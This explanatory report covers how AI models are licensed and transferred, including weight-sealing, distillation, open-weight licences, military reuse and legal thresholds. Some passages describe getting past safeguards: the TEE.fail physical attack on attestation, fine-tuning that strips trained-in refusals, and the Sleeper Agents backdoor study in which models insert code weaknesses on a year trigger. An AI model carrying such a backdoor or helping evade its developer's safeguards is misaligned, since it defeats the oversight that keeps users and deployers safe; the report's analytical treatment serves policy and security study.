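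The agreement also gave Microsoft, the licensee, the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If Microsoft uses OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before anyone has declared AGI, compute thresholds apply to the resulting models. OpenAI described the thresholds as significantly larger than the systems used to train leading models at the time, so they would limit Microsoft only if it tried to train models with far more compute than the leading models of 2025.

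Microsoft and OpenAI simplified their contract in April 2026. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but OpenAI can now grant the same rights to others and sell its products through any cloud provider (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on technical progress. OpenAI's announcement did not mention research methods, so it is unclear whether the shorter licence term for them still applies.

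Microsoft went through something like a quarrel with its licensor in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a few days. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that Microsoft had the rights, the people and the computing power to carry on if OpenAI disappeared. That was believable for existing models, because Microsoft was running them in its own data centres, but it was less certain that Microsoft could have made the next one. Microsoft has since trained the MAI models and now licenses them to others. This is poor evidence that a licence teaches the licensee to build models, because Microsoft also had enormous amounts of money and chips and hired experienced researchers from elsewhere.

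### Gemini at Apple and Mistral in the French armed forces

Apple and Google announced in January 2026 that the next generation of Apple's models would be based on Gemini under a multiyear agreement. Bloomberg had earlier reported that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year for a custom model with 1.2 trillion parameters. Apple's AI features would keep running on its devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple-run servers designed so that even Apple's staff cannot read users' requests.

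If Apple runs a Gemini-based model on its own servers, those servers must hold a copy of the weights. Google then couldn't end the service by closing an account, as it could with an ordinary cloud customer. The announcement left open whether Apple's engineers can read and change the weights or only run them, and what happens to the derived models when the agreement ends. Apple probably got good terms, because it had also considered models from OpenAI and Anthropic and could make suppliers compete, as South Korea did with its two fighter manufacturers. It could also offer a supplier access to well over a billion devices.

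In January 2026 the French defence ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a Paris company, that gives the armed forces and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models, software and services. The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, manages the agreement, and the models run on infrastructure that France controls. The announcement's wording leaves open whether the ministry can read the model weights or whether they are sealed.

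France has less to fear from a dispute with Mistral than a foreign customer would, whatever the contract allows. Mistral is subject to French courts and French emergency powers, and no other government can simply order it to stop serving the French army. Mistral has also published the weights of many of its models under permissive licences, so the ministry could keep a fallback copy without asking permission. The ministry would still need American chips to run that copy, and Mistral or a similar company to make the next model. Mistral's models have generally trailed the best American ones, so France gives up some capability in return for this security.

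### TikTok's recommendation algorithm

Both the United States and China had a say in the licence for TikTok's algorithm. In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to give up control of the American app, or app stores and hosting companies would have to drop it. The law also barred a continuing "operational relationship" between ByteDance and the American app, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm.

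China had already made sure that ByteDance could not sell without its consent. In August 2020, while the first Trump administration was pressing for a sale, Chinese ministries revised the catalogue of technologies whose export the state prohibits or restricts. They added personalised recommendation based on data analysis to the restricted category, which companies can export only with a government export licence. China's export rules apply to licensing patents and trade secrets as well as selling them, so ByteDance would also need approval to license the algorithm. But licensing was probably easier for Beijing to approve than a sale, because a Chinese company would still own the technology. After talks in Madrid in September 2025, a Chinese official said that the two sides had agreed on licensing the algorithm and other intellectual property.

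The deal closed on 22 January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each took 15 per cent of a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, just below the 20 per cent at which the law would have treated the company as foreign-controlled. The joint venture is responsible for content moderation, American users' data and the algorithm, which it retrains, tests and updates on American data in Oracle's cloud.

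The joint venture controls what Americans see on TikTok, but ByteDance did not sell the algorithm. ByteDance's global TikTok business also kept advertising, e-commerce and marketing in the United States, and it is responsible for keeping the American app compatible with the rest of TikTok.

In outline, a video recommendation system represents every user and every video as a list of numbers learned from past behaviour. It uses these numbers to estimate how likely a user is to finish a video, like it or share it. A formula then combines the estimates into one score, and the app shows the videos with the highest scores. Retraining on American data replaces the learned numbers but leaves the design unchanged, including the choice of signals, the structure of the model and the formula. If somebody had written a preference for certain topics into the formula, retraining would not remove it, and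 engineers would have to find it by reading the code.

The starting point of the retraining also matters. If the joint venture further trained ByteDance's weights, traces of the earlier behaviour could remain, whereas if it began with random weights, all the learned behaviour would come from American data. White House officials described a full retraining in 2025, but the contract is not public.

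A recommendation model goes out of date much faster than a language model. In 2022, ByteDance engineers described a system that fed users' behaviour back into the running model within minutes, because tastes shift and new videos keep arriving. A frozen copy of TikTok's weights would be noticeably worse within days. Most of the licence's value therefore comes from the code and the permission to keep training, combined with the American data. With these, the joint venture could probably keep the app running through a dispute with ByteDance. It would miss improvements to the design, and if ByteDance ended the licence, it would have to rely on American courts or have its own engineers write a replacement.

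Whether the licence complies with the American law may depend on ByteDance's continued involvement. If ByteDance handed over one copy and did nothing more, that would be hard to call an operational relationship. But if it keeps supplying improved versions, that looks a lot like the cooperation Congress ruled out, and each new version may also need Chinese approval. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, objected to a licence for this reason before the deal closed. President Trump had declared in an executive order of September 2025 that the plan satisfied the law. The joint venture has to choose between letting its algorithm drift away from the original and leaving ByteDance with influence.

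### How technical locks work

Oracle can monitor TikTok's algorithm because it owns the data centre. A supplier that sends weights to a customer's own site has to rely on hardware instead. The usual method is confidential computing, which works in five steps.

1. The supplier encrypts the weights before shipping them. Anyone who steals the disk or intercepts the transfer gets meaningless data.
2. The customer's server sets up a protected area of memory that its operating system and administrators cannot read. Recent Nvidia data-centre chips have a matching mode, which is necessary because the weights have to reach those chips to be of any use.
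3. The hardware computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software in the protected area and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the processor. This is remote attestation, or proof of what software is running. If the customer has altered the software so that it writes the weights to a file, the fingerprint will not match.
4. The supplier's key server checks the signature and the fingerprint. If both are right, it sends the decryption key in a form that only this protected area can open, and the weights become readable there and nowhere else.
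5. The key expires after a set time. To go on using the model, the machine has to pass the check again and get a new one.

When a key expires, the supplier can cut off the customer by refusing to renew it. With a 30-day key, a customer can keep working through a connection outage of up to a month, but has at most a month to find another model if the supplier refuses to renew. A submarine base or an intelligence agency that allows no outside connection needs a much longer key, or a courier who brings new ones. An isolated machine also has no independent way to tell the date, and its owner can set an ordinary clock back, so the supplier needs a tamper-resistant clock or counter inside the hardware. Most customers that want a model on their own premises want it because they do not trust the connection or the supplier, so a short key defeats their purpose.

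### What the owner of the building can still attack

These locks work best against software attacks and are much weaker against someone who can open the machine and take as long as they need. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail that uses a device costing less than $1,000. The attacker fits the device between a server's memory module and its circuit board, where it records the encrypted data passing through. The encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same output, and the researchers used these patterns to recover the secret key that signs attestation reports.

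With that key, an attacker can obtain the decryption key for the weights without breaking into the protected area. An ordinary computer can send the supplier a forged report that looks like one from a genuine sealed machine, and the key server will reply with the decryption key. The researchers showed that the attack also undermined attestation for Nvidia's chips. Intel and AMD, which make the processors, said they did not design these features to withstand this kind of physical attack.

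Suppliers can make such attacks harder with cameras, their own guards, or cases that erase the keys when someone opens them. These measures are probably enough to stop a company that wants to save on licence fees. They may not stop a government with an intelligence service, which can buy the same server model to practise on. The attack also has to succeed only once, because anyone who has the decrypted file can copy it. A supplier could make tiny changes to the weights that differ for each customer, but this would only help it trace the source of a leak afterwards.

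Even if a lock protects the weights perfectly, the customer can collect as many of the model's answers as its hardware can produce and use them for distillation. If the site is isolated, the supplier also cannot see what the customer uses the model for. The refusals the developer trained into the model still apply, but the developer will not notice if a customer spends months looking for a way around them.

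### The American AI Exports Program

The US government began organising such exports itself in July 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14320 on exporting the American AI "technology stack". The government wants other countries to build on American technology before they build on Chinese technology. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, on sharing a "trusted, sovereign AI stack" with the world. How sovereign the buyers will be depends on what the export packages contain.

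The rules are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A group of companies under an American lead member has to offer products or services in five layers:

- hardware and infrastructure, including chips, servers and cloud services;
- data pipelines and labelling;
- AI models and systems;
- security for those models and systems;
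- applications for particular uses, with defence among the examples.

American content should normally make up at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value, and Americans should own at least 51 per cent of the company that owns the model. The department can make an exception for a foreign "national champion", but only in a package for the champion's own country. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), by the Berlin think-tank GPPi, gives the hypothetical example of Mistral supplying the model in a package for France.

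Companies had submitted 78 applications when the window closed on 30 June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Officials said this exceeded their expectations, but GPPi cites a Politico report in which former Commerce officials said it was far fewer than expected. The department had meant to decide within about 80 days of receiving each application, but it announced the first designations on 16 November, about two months later than that schedule implied. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the department chose 33 consortia and that the scheme is now called the American SI Exports Program (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"). Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* counts only 19 lead companies,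 because several lead more than one consortium.

A designated consortium gets help from American diplomats, faster review of its export licence applications and referrals for federal finance. It does not get a contract or a guaranteed export licence, a distinction that matters more since the government intervened against Anthropic's models in June. The federal finance available is also modest compared with private investment. IFP, a Washington think-tank, estimates that the two likely lenders together have about $305 billion for all their projects over six years, while the largest American cloud companies were expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone.

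The rules allow a consortium to hand over weights but don't require it. A company can satisfy the model layer with a "service", such as remote access. Before the call for proposals, IFP complained that the executive order did not define "deployment", and asked the government to include cloud services that American companies operate. It reasoned that subscriptions keep customers, and that an American operator can check who its customers are and revoke their access. The call then listed cloud services in the hardware layer, so a consortium can now provide the whole package through remote access.

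Salesforce seems to have done that. Its package runs on its own cloud architecture on US infrastructure, with AI agents that use Salesforce's xGen models and other companies' models. A buyer would get applications and accounts, but probably not a copy of any model's weights. This is only one of 33 packages, and Salesforce was likely to offer online software because that is what it sells. Other consortia may put machines in the buyer's country.

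A buyer is most likely to get the weights if the package contains an open-weight model. The rules relax the ownership requirement for such models if an American-owned company handles the deployment, fine-tuning, security and support. They exclude Chinese open-weight models, although these are among the cheapest and most widely used. A buyer that also controlled the chips could keep running an open-weight model after its relations with the US broke down. A second route, which opened on 30 November, might also help. It lets companies apply for support for a single deal and supply only the layers that the deal needs, so a government with its own data centre could ask for a model alone.

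For countries that worry about foreign control, IFP recommends data centres on their own soil combined with confidential computing. This uses the same hardware as a sealed deployment, but to keep the American operator from reading the customer's data rather than to keep the customer from reading the supplier's weights. That would reassure a health ministry worried about patient records, but it would do nothing to address fears of being cut off.

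GPPi sees a risk that Washington will offer export-restricted technology only to countries that buy American products in every layer. It also considers the possibility that the administration has no clear plan and is leaving the strategy to industry. The programme's loose rules on what a package must contain fit the second explanation somewhat better, but they would not stop a later administration official from imposing that condition on buyers.

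### Weights for licensed national entities

Some allies will not be satisfied with access that another government can revoke. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a way to give them the weights without publishing them. The United States, its allies and the leading companies would jointly pay for a very large computing cluster, probably in the United States, and train a frontier model on it. The project could serve all users from that cluster, or it could send the weights to one or more licensed entities in each participating country, such as companies or public agencies. Each entity would fine-tune the model for local purposes and sell or provide access in its own country, with shorter delays than from a distant data centre.

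Belfield compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium to a low level and ships it to power stations abroad, monitored by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A similar agency for AI would monitor the licensees. Its inspectors would try to prevent them from copying the model, passing it on, or fine-tuning it in ways that give it dangerous abilities.

The comparison with nuclear fuel works better for the institutions than for the material. IAEA inspectors can count and weigh a power station's fuel, and if someone has diverted some of it, their measurements will not match the records. Copying a model file leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the copy. Low-enriched uranium also needs much more enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, whereas model weights have all their capabilities when delivered. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor the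 machines and the people who use them.

In a separate proposal for an agreement on advanced chips, Belfield discusses several chip features that could help. One is a location check. A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic puzzle and times the reply, which cannot travel faster than light. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so an extra 8,000 kilometres adds an easily measured 80 milliseconds or so to the round trip. This is far more than the few microseconds Belfield expects between a chip in Europe and one in China. However, a slow network can make a nearby chip look distant. Another feature would make the chip slow down or stop unless it keeps receiving signed approval from outside, which amounts to an expiring key for the hardware.

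Both features work only on chips that have them, and millions of capable chips without them are already in circulation. A stolen copy could run on eight unregistered accelerators, so the scheme needs tight control over advanced chips everywhere. Belfield therefore proposes selling them only to countries that accept inspections.

Every additional licensee is another place from which the weights can leak. If each site had, for illustration, a 2 per cent chance a year of leaking the weights, the chance of a leak within five years would be about 10 per cent with one site and about 64 per cent with ten. Belfield wants very strict security at the central cluster and noted in 2024 that no AI company had reached even the third of five levels in a widely used scale. At that level, a company could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. Licensees would need the fourth or fifth level to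 keep out a hostile state, and some would be starting with less experience than the AI companies.

Belfield expects Washington to make the main decisions and the allies to have influence mostly because they could leave. An ally that left with readable weights would keep a model that stayed competitive for perhaps a year. If the weights were sealed and the keys expired quickly, it would lose the model within weeks, and its licence would have been worth little more than a subscription. The United States would presumably insist on sealed weights. An ally with a good hardware laboratory might sign anyway, knowing that it could probably unseal them.

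## Modification after transfer, from fine-tuning to open-weight derivatives

A recipient that can read a model's weights can also change them. This means changing numbers in a file, which a small team can do on rented machines. Modifying a weapon usually requires changes to hardware. Russian engineers, for example, had to redesign the Geran's airframe before it could withstand jet speeds. How much a team gains from modifying a model depends on its method and on how good the model was to begin with.

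### Ways to change a model

To fine-tune a model, the recipient needs examples (often questions with good answers), people who can judge them, and more memory than it takes to run the model. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 GB. Full fine-tuning also requires storing a correction for every parameter and running averages of earlier corrections, which brings the total to roughly 1,600 GB, or the memory of a dozen accelerators with 141 GB each. Engineers can avoid most of this extra memory use by training an adapter and leaving the original parameters unchanged. Fine-tuning works well for changing how a model uses what it learned in earlier training, such as the format of its answers or its tone in a given language. It is less reliable for teaching a large body of new facts.

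Developers who want to add knowledge to a model use continued pretraining. The model keeps training to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), but now on text such as program code, legal archives or a language that the original developer neglected. This takes billions of tokens, and the model can lose what it learned earlier unless engineers mix some of the older material back in. Meta made most versions of Code Llama, its 2023 programming model, by training Llama 2 on 500 billion more tokens, mostly code. Meta had originally trained Llama 2 on two trillion tokens.

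Merging needs no training at all. Suppose that one team has fine-tuned a model for Ukrainian and another has fine-tuned the same model for medical questions. An engineer can subtract the original weights from each version to find what each team changed, and then add both sets of changes to the original:

merged model = original + (Ukrainian version − original) + (medical version − original)

Merging the weights of two fine-tuned models often produces a model with the skills of both, though the changes from fine-tuning can interfere with each other. The method works only if the two models have the same design, and usually only if they derive from the same original model. It combines their existing abilities and adds no new ones.

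Compression adds no abilities either, but it lets more people run the model. Storing each parameter in half a byte shrinks the 200 GB file to 50 GB, which fits on one accelerator.

For distillation, the recipient needs answers from the stronger model (the teacher) and a model of its own to train (the student).

Further training can also weaken or remove the safeguards the original developer trained into a model. Özcan and colleagues point out that well-meaning users sometimes do this by accident.

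### What a change costs

A common rule of thumb for the computing work in training is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the network performs two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust each parameter takes about four more. Many large open-weight models use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those parameters count toward the total.

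For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the rule gives 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning the same model on one billion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁰ operations, which is 15,000 times fewer. This is also the ratio of the token counts, because the number of parameters is the same in both cases.

An Nvidia H100, a widely used accelerator, can sustain about 400 trillion operations a second in training. At that rate, the original run would take 10,000 of them 26 days, and the fine-tune would take eight of them a little over two days. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, the original run costs almost $19 million and the fine-tune about $1,250. Both figures exclude failed attempts and staff, and the examples for the fine-tune probably cost more than the computing.

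Some derivative models involve much more than light adjustment. Anysphere, the company behind the programming tool Cursor, released a model called Composer 2 in March 2026. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anysphere disclosed only later that it had started from Kimi, a model by the Chinese developer Moonshot. A Cursor executive then said that only about a quarter of the compute in the finished model had come from the base. If so, Anysphere put about three times as much compute into Composer 2 as Moonshot had put into the base. Anysphere still avoided the original training run and the experiments that led up to it.

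A derivative model becomes outdated when its base does. The team that fine-tuned it can repeat the process on a better base, so the team's training examples and tests stay useful longer than the modified weights. A recipient that bought the derivative without the examples would have to go back to the seller for an update.

### Distillation with and without permission

A developer distils a model by collecting its answers to a large number of prompts, discarding the bad ones and fine-tuning another model on the rest. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that expressly allowed this. DeepSeek also used about 800,000 examples from R1 to train six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. Each resulting model is still subject to its base model's licence as well as DeepSeek's own.

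The leading American developers forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models. When two US House committees opened an investigation of Chinese AI firms in April 2026, they accepted that distillation can be legitimate but objected to fraudulent accounts, proxy networks and breaches of the terms of service, according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* recounts that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February of using large numbers of fraudulent accounts to extract outputs.

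In September three US security agencies went further. In a joint report, summarised in Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), they accused six Chinese developers of extracting "billions of tokens" from American models since late 2024 and described distillation as the core of the developers' strategy. Ten billion tokens would be less than a thousandth of the 15 trillion in the example above, so distillation on this scale cannot have supplied most of the knowledge in the Chinese models. It could have supplied much of the material for the later stages of training, in which developers use far fewer examples and a model learns to reason, write programs and use tools. Those stages contribute a lot to a model's quality, so the agencies may be right about the strategy even though the volume looks small.

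A ban on distillation is hard to enforce because the model's owner sees only questions and answers. A customer collecting training data can look like one running a busy service, especially if it spreads its questions over thousands of accounts.

### Open-weight release as a licence to everyone

A developer that publishes its weights grants a licence to anyone who downloads them, including its competitors and foreign armies. It can't refuse a particular recipient, and its remaining leverage is its control over the next version.

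Permissive open-source licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow almost any use or modification as long as the notices stay with the file. Meta's own licence for Llama prohibits military use, among other things, and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. Moonshot licenses Kimi K2.5 under MIT with an added condition that any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name.

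In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked at the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. They found that 85 per cent had an explicit licence and about 61 per cent had a permissive one, but only 21 per cent had an acceptable-use policy. Chinese developers in particular have used permissive licences. CNAS (2026), a Washington think-tank, notes that Zhipu, Moonshot, ByteDance and Alibaba all released new open-weight systems under permissive licences around the Lunar New Year of 2026.

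These terms may not last. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, found that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging Chinese government policy under which developers could release basic models freely but would need a security review for frontier models and would have to keep the most sensitive ones inside China. Neither change would affect files already downloaded under older terms. A company that built on those files could keep using them but might have to pay for a newer model or do without one.

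### How terms get lost in model families

Derivatives of open-weight models have derivatives of their own, and researchers can draw family trees from the parent models that uploaders declare on Hugging Face. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced 1.86 million models this way in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. They found that licences tend to drift from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive or copyleft ones (copyleft licences require derivatives to keep the same terms). This drift often violates the parent model's licence. Documentation also gets shorter and uses more template text with each generation.

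More licence terms disappear when programmers build models into applications. Jewitt and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences from models to the software projects that use them. In 35.5 per cent of these model-to-project transitions, the project dropped restrictive clauses by adopting a permissive licence.

A programmer who fine-tunes a Llama model and uploads it with an Apache licence cannot grant rights that Meta kept, so Meta's restrictions may still apply. But the next user sees only the Apache licence and has no reason to look further. Both studies rely on what people declare and miss derivatives that are unpublished or whose makers don't name the parent model, so they probably undercount the losses.

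Alibaba's Qwen models alone have more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), as reported by longform.social. No licensor could check that many by hand. Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card for each model, listing its ancestors and the other models that influenced its training. The card would help honest developers, who may not know what their base model learned from, but it wouldn't stop people from hiding a model's origin.

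### Why terms of use bind weakly

Even terms that stay attached to a model may have little legal force. Open-source licences rest on copyright, which lets the owner set conditions on copying the work. Copyright protects human authorship, but an algorithm sets a model's weights, so they may not qualify. No court has settled the question, but Chae and colleagues think weights are less likely to qualify than source code. If they do not, copying them without permission does not infringe copyright, and the owner has to rely on contract law, or on trade secret law if the weights have not been published.

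A contract requires both parties to agree, and American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website only links to, without making users accept them or giving clear notice. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but Chae and colleagues found no reference to it in the licence or the model cards (each model's description page), so somebody who downloads Qwen could truthfully say they never saw it. The policy also conflicts with the Apache licence on most Qwen models, which grants broad rights without limiting the purpose of use. Meta is in a better position with Llama because its use policy is part of the licence, and users have to accept the terms before downloading from the official page, although somebody who gets the file from a friend doesn't go through that step.

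The licensor also has to find out about a breach, but the publisher of an open-weight model cannot see what users do with it after they download it. Even if the publisher discovers a breach by a foreign army, it has practically no remedy. Courts in the publisher's country cannot inspect a military laboratory abroad, and courts in the army's country are unlikely to help. Commercial licensors usually punish a breach by refusing to supply the next version, but this does not work when the next version is also public.

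### Military use in China and Russia

In June 2024, researchers from several Chinese institutions, including two under the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, described a military chatbot called ChatBIT. They had fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on about 100,000 military dialogue records. If each record had 500 tokens, the training would have taken about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or less than three hours on one H100 GPU. When Reuters reported the work that November, Meta said that the use was unauthorised and broke its policy, and that one outdated model hardly mattered compared with China's own investment in AI. Days later, Meta allowed US defence agencies to use Llama.

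ChatBIT was a research project, and nobody has shown that Chinese units used it. The researchers said that it reached about 90 per cent of GPT-4's ability, by their own measure. China now has much better open-weight models of its own, so the case matters mainly as early evidence that a prohibition in a licence achieves little.

Russia has more need of other countries' models. Bondar finds that it has given up competing at the frontier and builds applications for government and military use on Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek. This suits a country under sanctions, because nobody has to approve the transfer and developers can run the models on isolated machines. A companion study, CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, shows that the work has progressed unevenly. On a readiness scale from 1 to 9, Russian military assessments put image and sound processing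 at 6 to 9 but text analysis at only 1 to 3, and the armed forces had no certified text system in operation. The study calls military adaptation of large language models likely, but its evidence for their use at the front is weak because it relies partly on what civilian companies in Russia already do.

The evidence is better for small vision models. The V2U drone reportedly runs a trained version of YOLOv5, a free object-detection network that can run on a board the size of a credit card. The American company that publishes YOLOv5 requires anyone who distributes software based on it to release that software's source code, which the V2U's makers will presumably not do.

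Russian developers have also worked on tools for modifying models repeatedly. Bondar describes Mushtra-E, a system from the drone maker Kronshtadt that takes in footage from a unit's own drones, checks it, retrains the recognition model and sends the new version back to the aircraft. It comes in versions for air bases, headquarters and field units. Drone companies seldom give their joint-venture partners retraining tools like these. Kronshtadt lists the system on its website, but that does not show that units use it, and the company was reportedly close to bankruptcy by August 2025. The defence ministry's collection of drone video is probably more important. In 2025 the ministry began linking footage to the results of each strike, which gives developers labelled examples for any model they choose to adapt.

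President Putin said in November 2025 that defence and state administration must use only AI developed in Russia. A fine-tuned Qwen model running on Russian machines doesn't meet that standard, though it gives the army most of the independence it needs for daily use. Russian developers will still need foreign laboratories to publish the next base model.

### American companies and Chinese models

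The United States is both the main source of frontier models and a large user of Chinese ones. On 20 November 2026, the two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation that drew partly on documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, writes that these companies chose Chinese models because the models perform well, respond quickly, cost less and can be adapted. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through a developer's paid service. Airbnb told the committees that proprietary models gave it "limited flexibility", compared with "full flexibility" for open-weight ones.

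Nobody knows how common this is. Uren cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to different models. In August, 60 per cent of American token requests on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers compare models, so they probably use cheap ones more than most companies do. But the figure leaves out every company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines.

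The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese models to Huawei's telecommunications equipment, which Congress had to set aside $5 billion to remove from American networks. It warns that a model is harder to trace because companies can adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside other products, as Composer 2 showed. But a model should often be easier to replace, since a company that has kept its training examples can fine-tune another base model for a few thousand dollars and then spend its time on testing. The committee itself speaks of months of work to replace a model, against years for network equipment. Anysphere would pay more because it put so much training into Composer 2. It told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. By then Anysphere belonged to SpaceX,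 which develops its own Grok models, so it had an obvious alternative and a commercial reason to use it.

Uren finds the committees' case on security vague because it relies on faults that ordinary tests might miss, and any AI system could have such faults. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) shows that they are possible. It describes models trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived further safety training, so a recipient cannot assume that its own fine-tuning will remove something a supplier put in on purpose. No public evidence shows that a Chinese developer has done this, and companies can limit the damage by not trusting the model. DoorDash, for example, told the committees that it treats the model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and accepts only secure file formats.

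The committees made 12 recommendations. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists among them a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and an AI "bill of materials", a record of the models inside a product. The committees also want a national programme for American open-weight models, with "lawful access" to American companies' frontier models for training. That would amount to licensed distillation, in which closed developers let selected American teams do what the US government accuses Chinese companies of doing without permission. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would need a reason to agree, because the resulting free models would compete with their own.

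### Scrutiny and independence

Supporters of open release reply that the same lack of control protects users. Anyone can test published weights without asking the developer. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, completed an assessment on 8 July. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. Researchers can also look inside the network, compare a derivative with its parent, and repeat a test on the same model years later. A closed developer can offer outsiders some of this, but it decides who gets access and can change the model between tests.

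Independence is easier to demonstrate. Customers who ran an open-weight model on their own machines in June 2026 lost nothing when Anthropic had to switch off its two best models. In a July letter to DoorDash, which the House Homeland Security Committee published, the committees' chairmen acknowledged that Chinese open-weight models offer an alternative to reliance on a small number of proprietary suppliers. The benefit is largest for countries that have no frontier developer. They still depend on others to publish better models, but many developers in several countries now do so, and none of them can cut off the rest of the world alone.

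However, scrutiny does not undo a release. If testers find a dangerous ability three weeks after publication, they can warn people, but thousands of copies already exist. South Korea experienced the consequences in the autumn of 2026. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, an attacker breached several of the country's largest banks with a free Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

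### Removing dangerous material before release

A developer can build a control into a model's weights by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Moonshot did this for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026, and published the weights in November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the company removed material on cyberattacks, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Every copy has the lower score, regardless of its holder or licence.

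The previous Kimi model had scored 33 per cent, so the filter removed only about a sixth of the improvement. A model that understands software well can work out many attacks without having read about them, and no developer could remove everything that helps with hacking without making the model worse at programming.

Filtering should work better for knowledge that a model cannot easily derive from other subjects. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by removing text relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with about seven billion parameters. The filtered models resisted relearning this material through up to 300 million tokens of further training on such text, far longer than models with safeguards added only at the end of training, and they did no worse on unrelated subjects. But they could still use the missing information if somebody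 put it in the prompt. A recipient with the material, the experts and enough computing power can also teach it to the model through continued pretraining. Filtering therefore protects better against amateurs than against a state, which could probably do this.

### When a derivative becomes a new model in law

Regulators have to decide how much change turns somebody else's model into a new one. The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, such as documenting how it was trained. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the Act left open who is responsible after a modification. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the change is significant. The Commission assumes a change is significant when it takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.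 According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, companies will become providers this way only in exceptional cases, and their duties will cover only the modification.

For the model with 100 billion parameters, a third of the original compute is 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about five trillion further tokens. The one-billion-token fine-tune reaches one five-thousandth of that. A different threshold applies if the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original compute. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* gives the substitutes: a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original counts as a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it does not. The example model falls just below the 10²⁵ operations at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so the lower threshold would apply unless the Commission had classed it as a systemic-risk model anyway. If the developer keeps its training figures secret, a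 licensee that modifies the model could therefore take on a provider's legal duties after only 56 billion tokens, rather than five trillion.

The US rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced, set out when somebody needed an export licence to send a model's weights abroad. It exempted published weights and most models derived from them. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that a derivative lost this exemption if the additional training took more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the compute used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. A quarter is higher only if that model took more than 10²⁶ operations, so the fixed figure applies to the example. It corresponds to training on about 42 trillion tokens, nearly three times as many as in the original training.

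| Further training of the example model | Operations | EU guideline | US rule of January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens | 6 × 10²⁰ | Modifier is not a provider | Exempt |
| 500 billion tokens | 3 × 10²³ | Modifier is not a provider, if the original compute is known | Exempt |
| 6 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | Modifier becomes a provider | Exempt |
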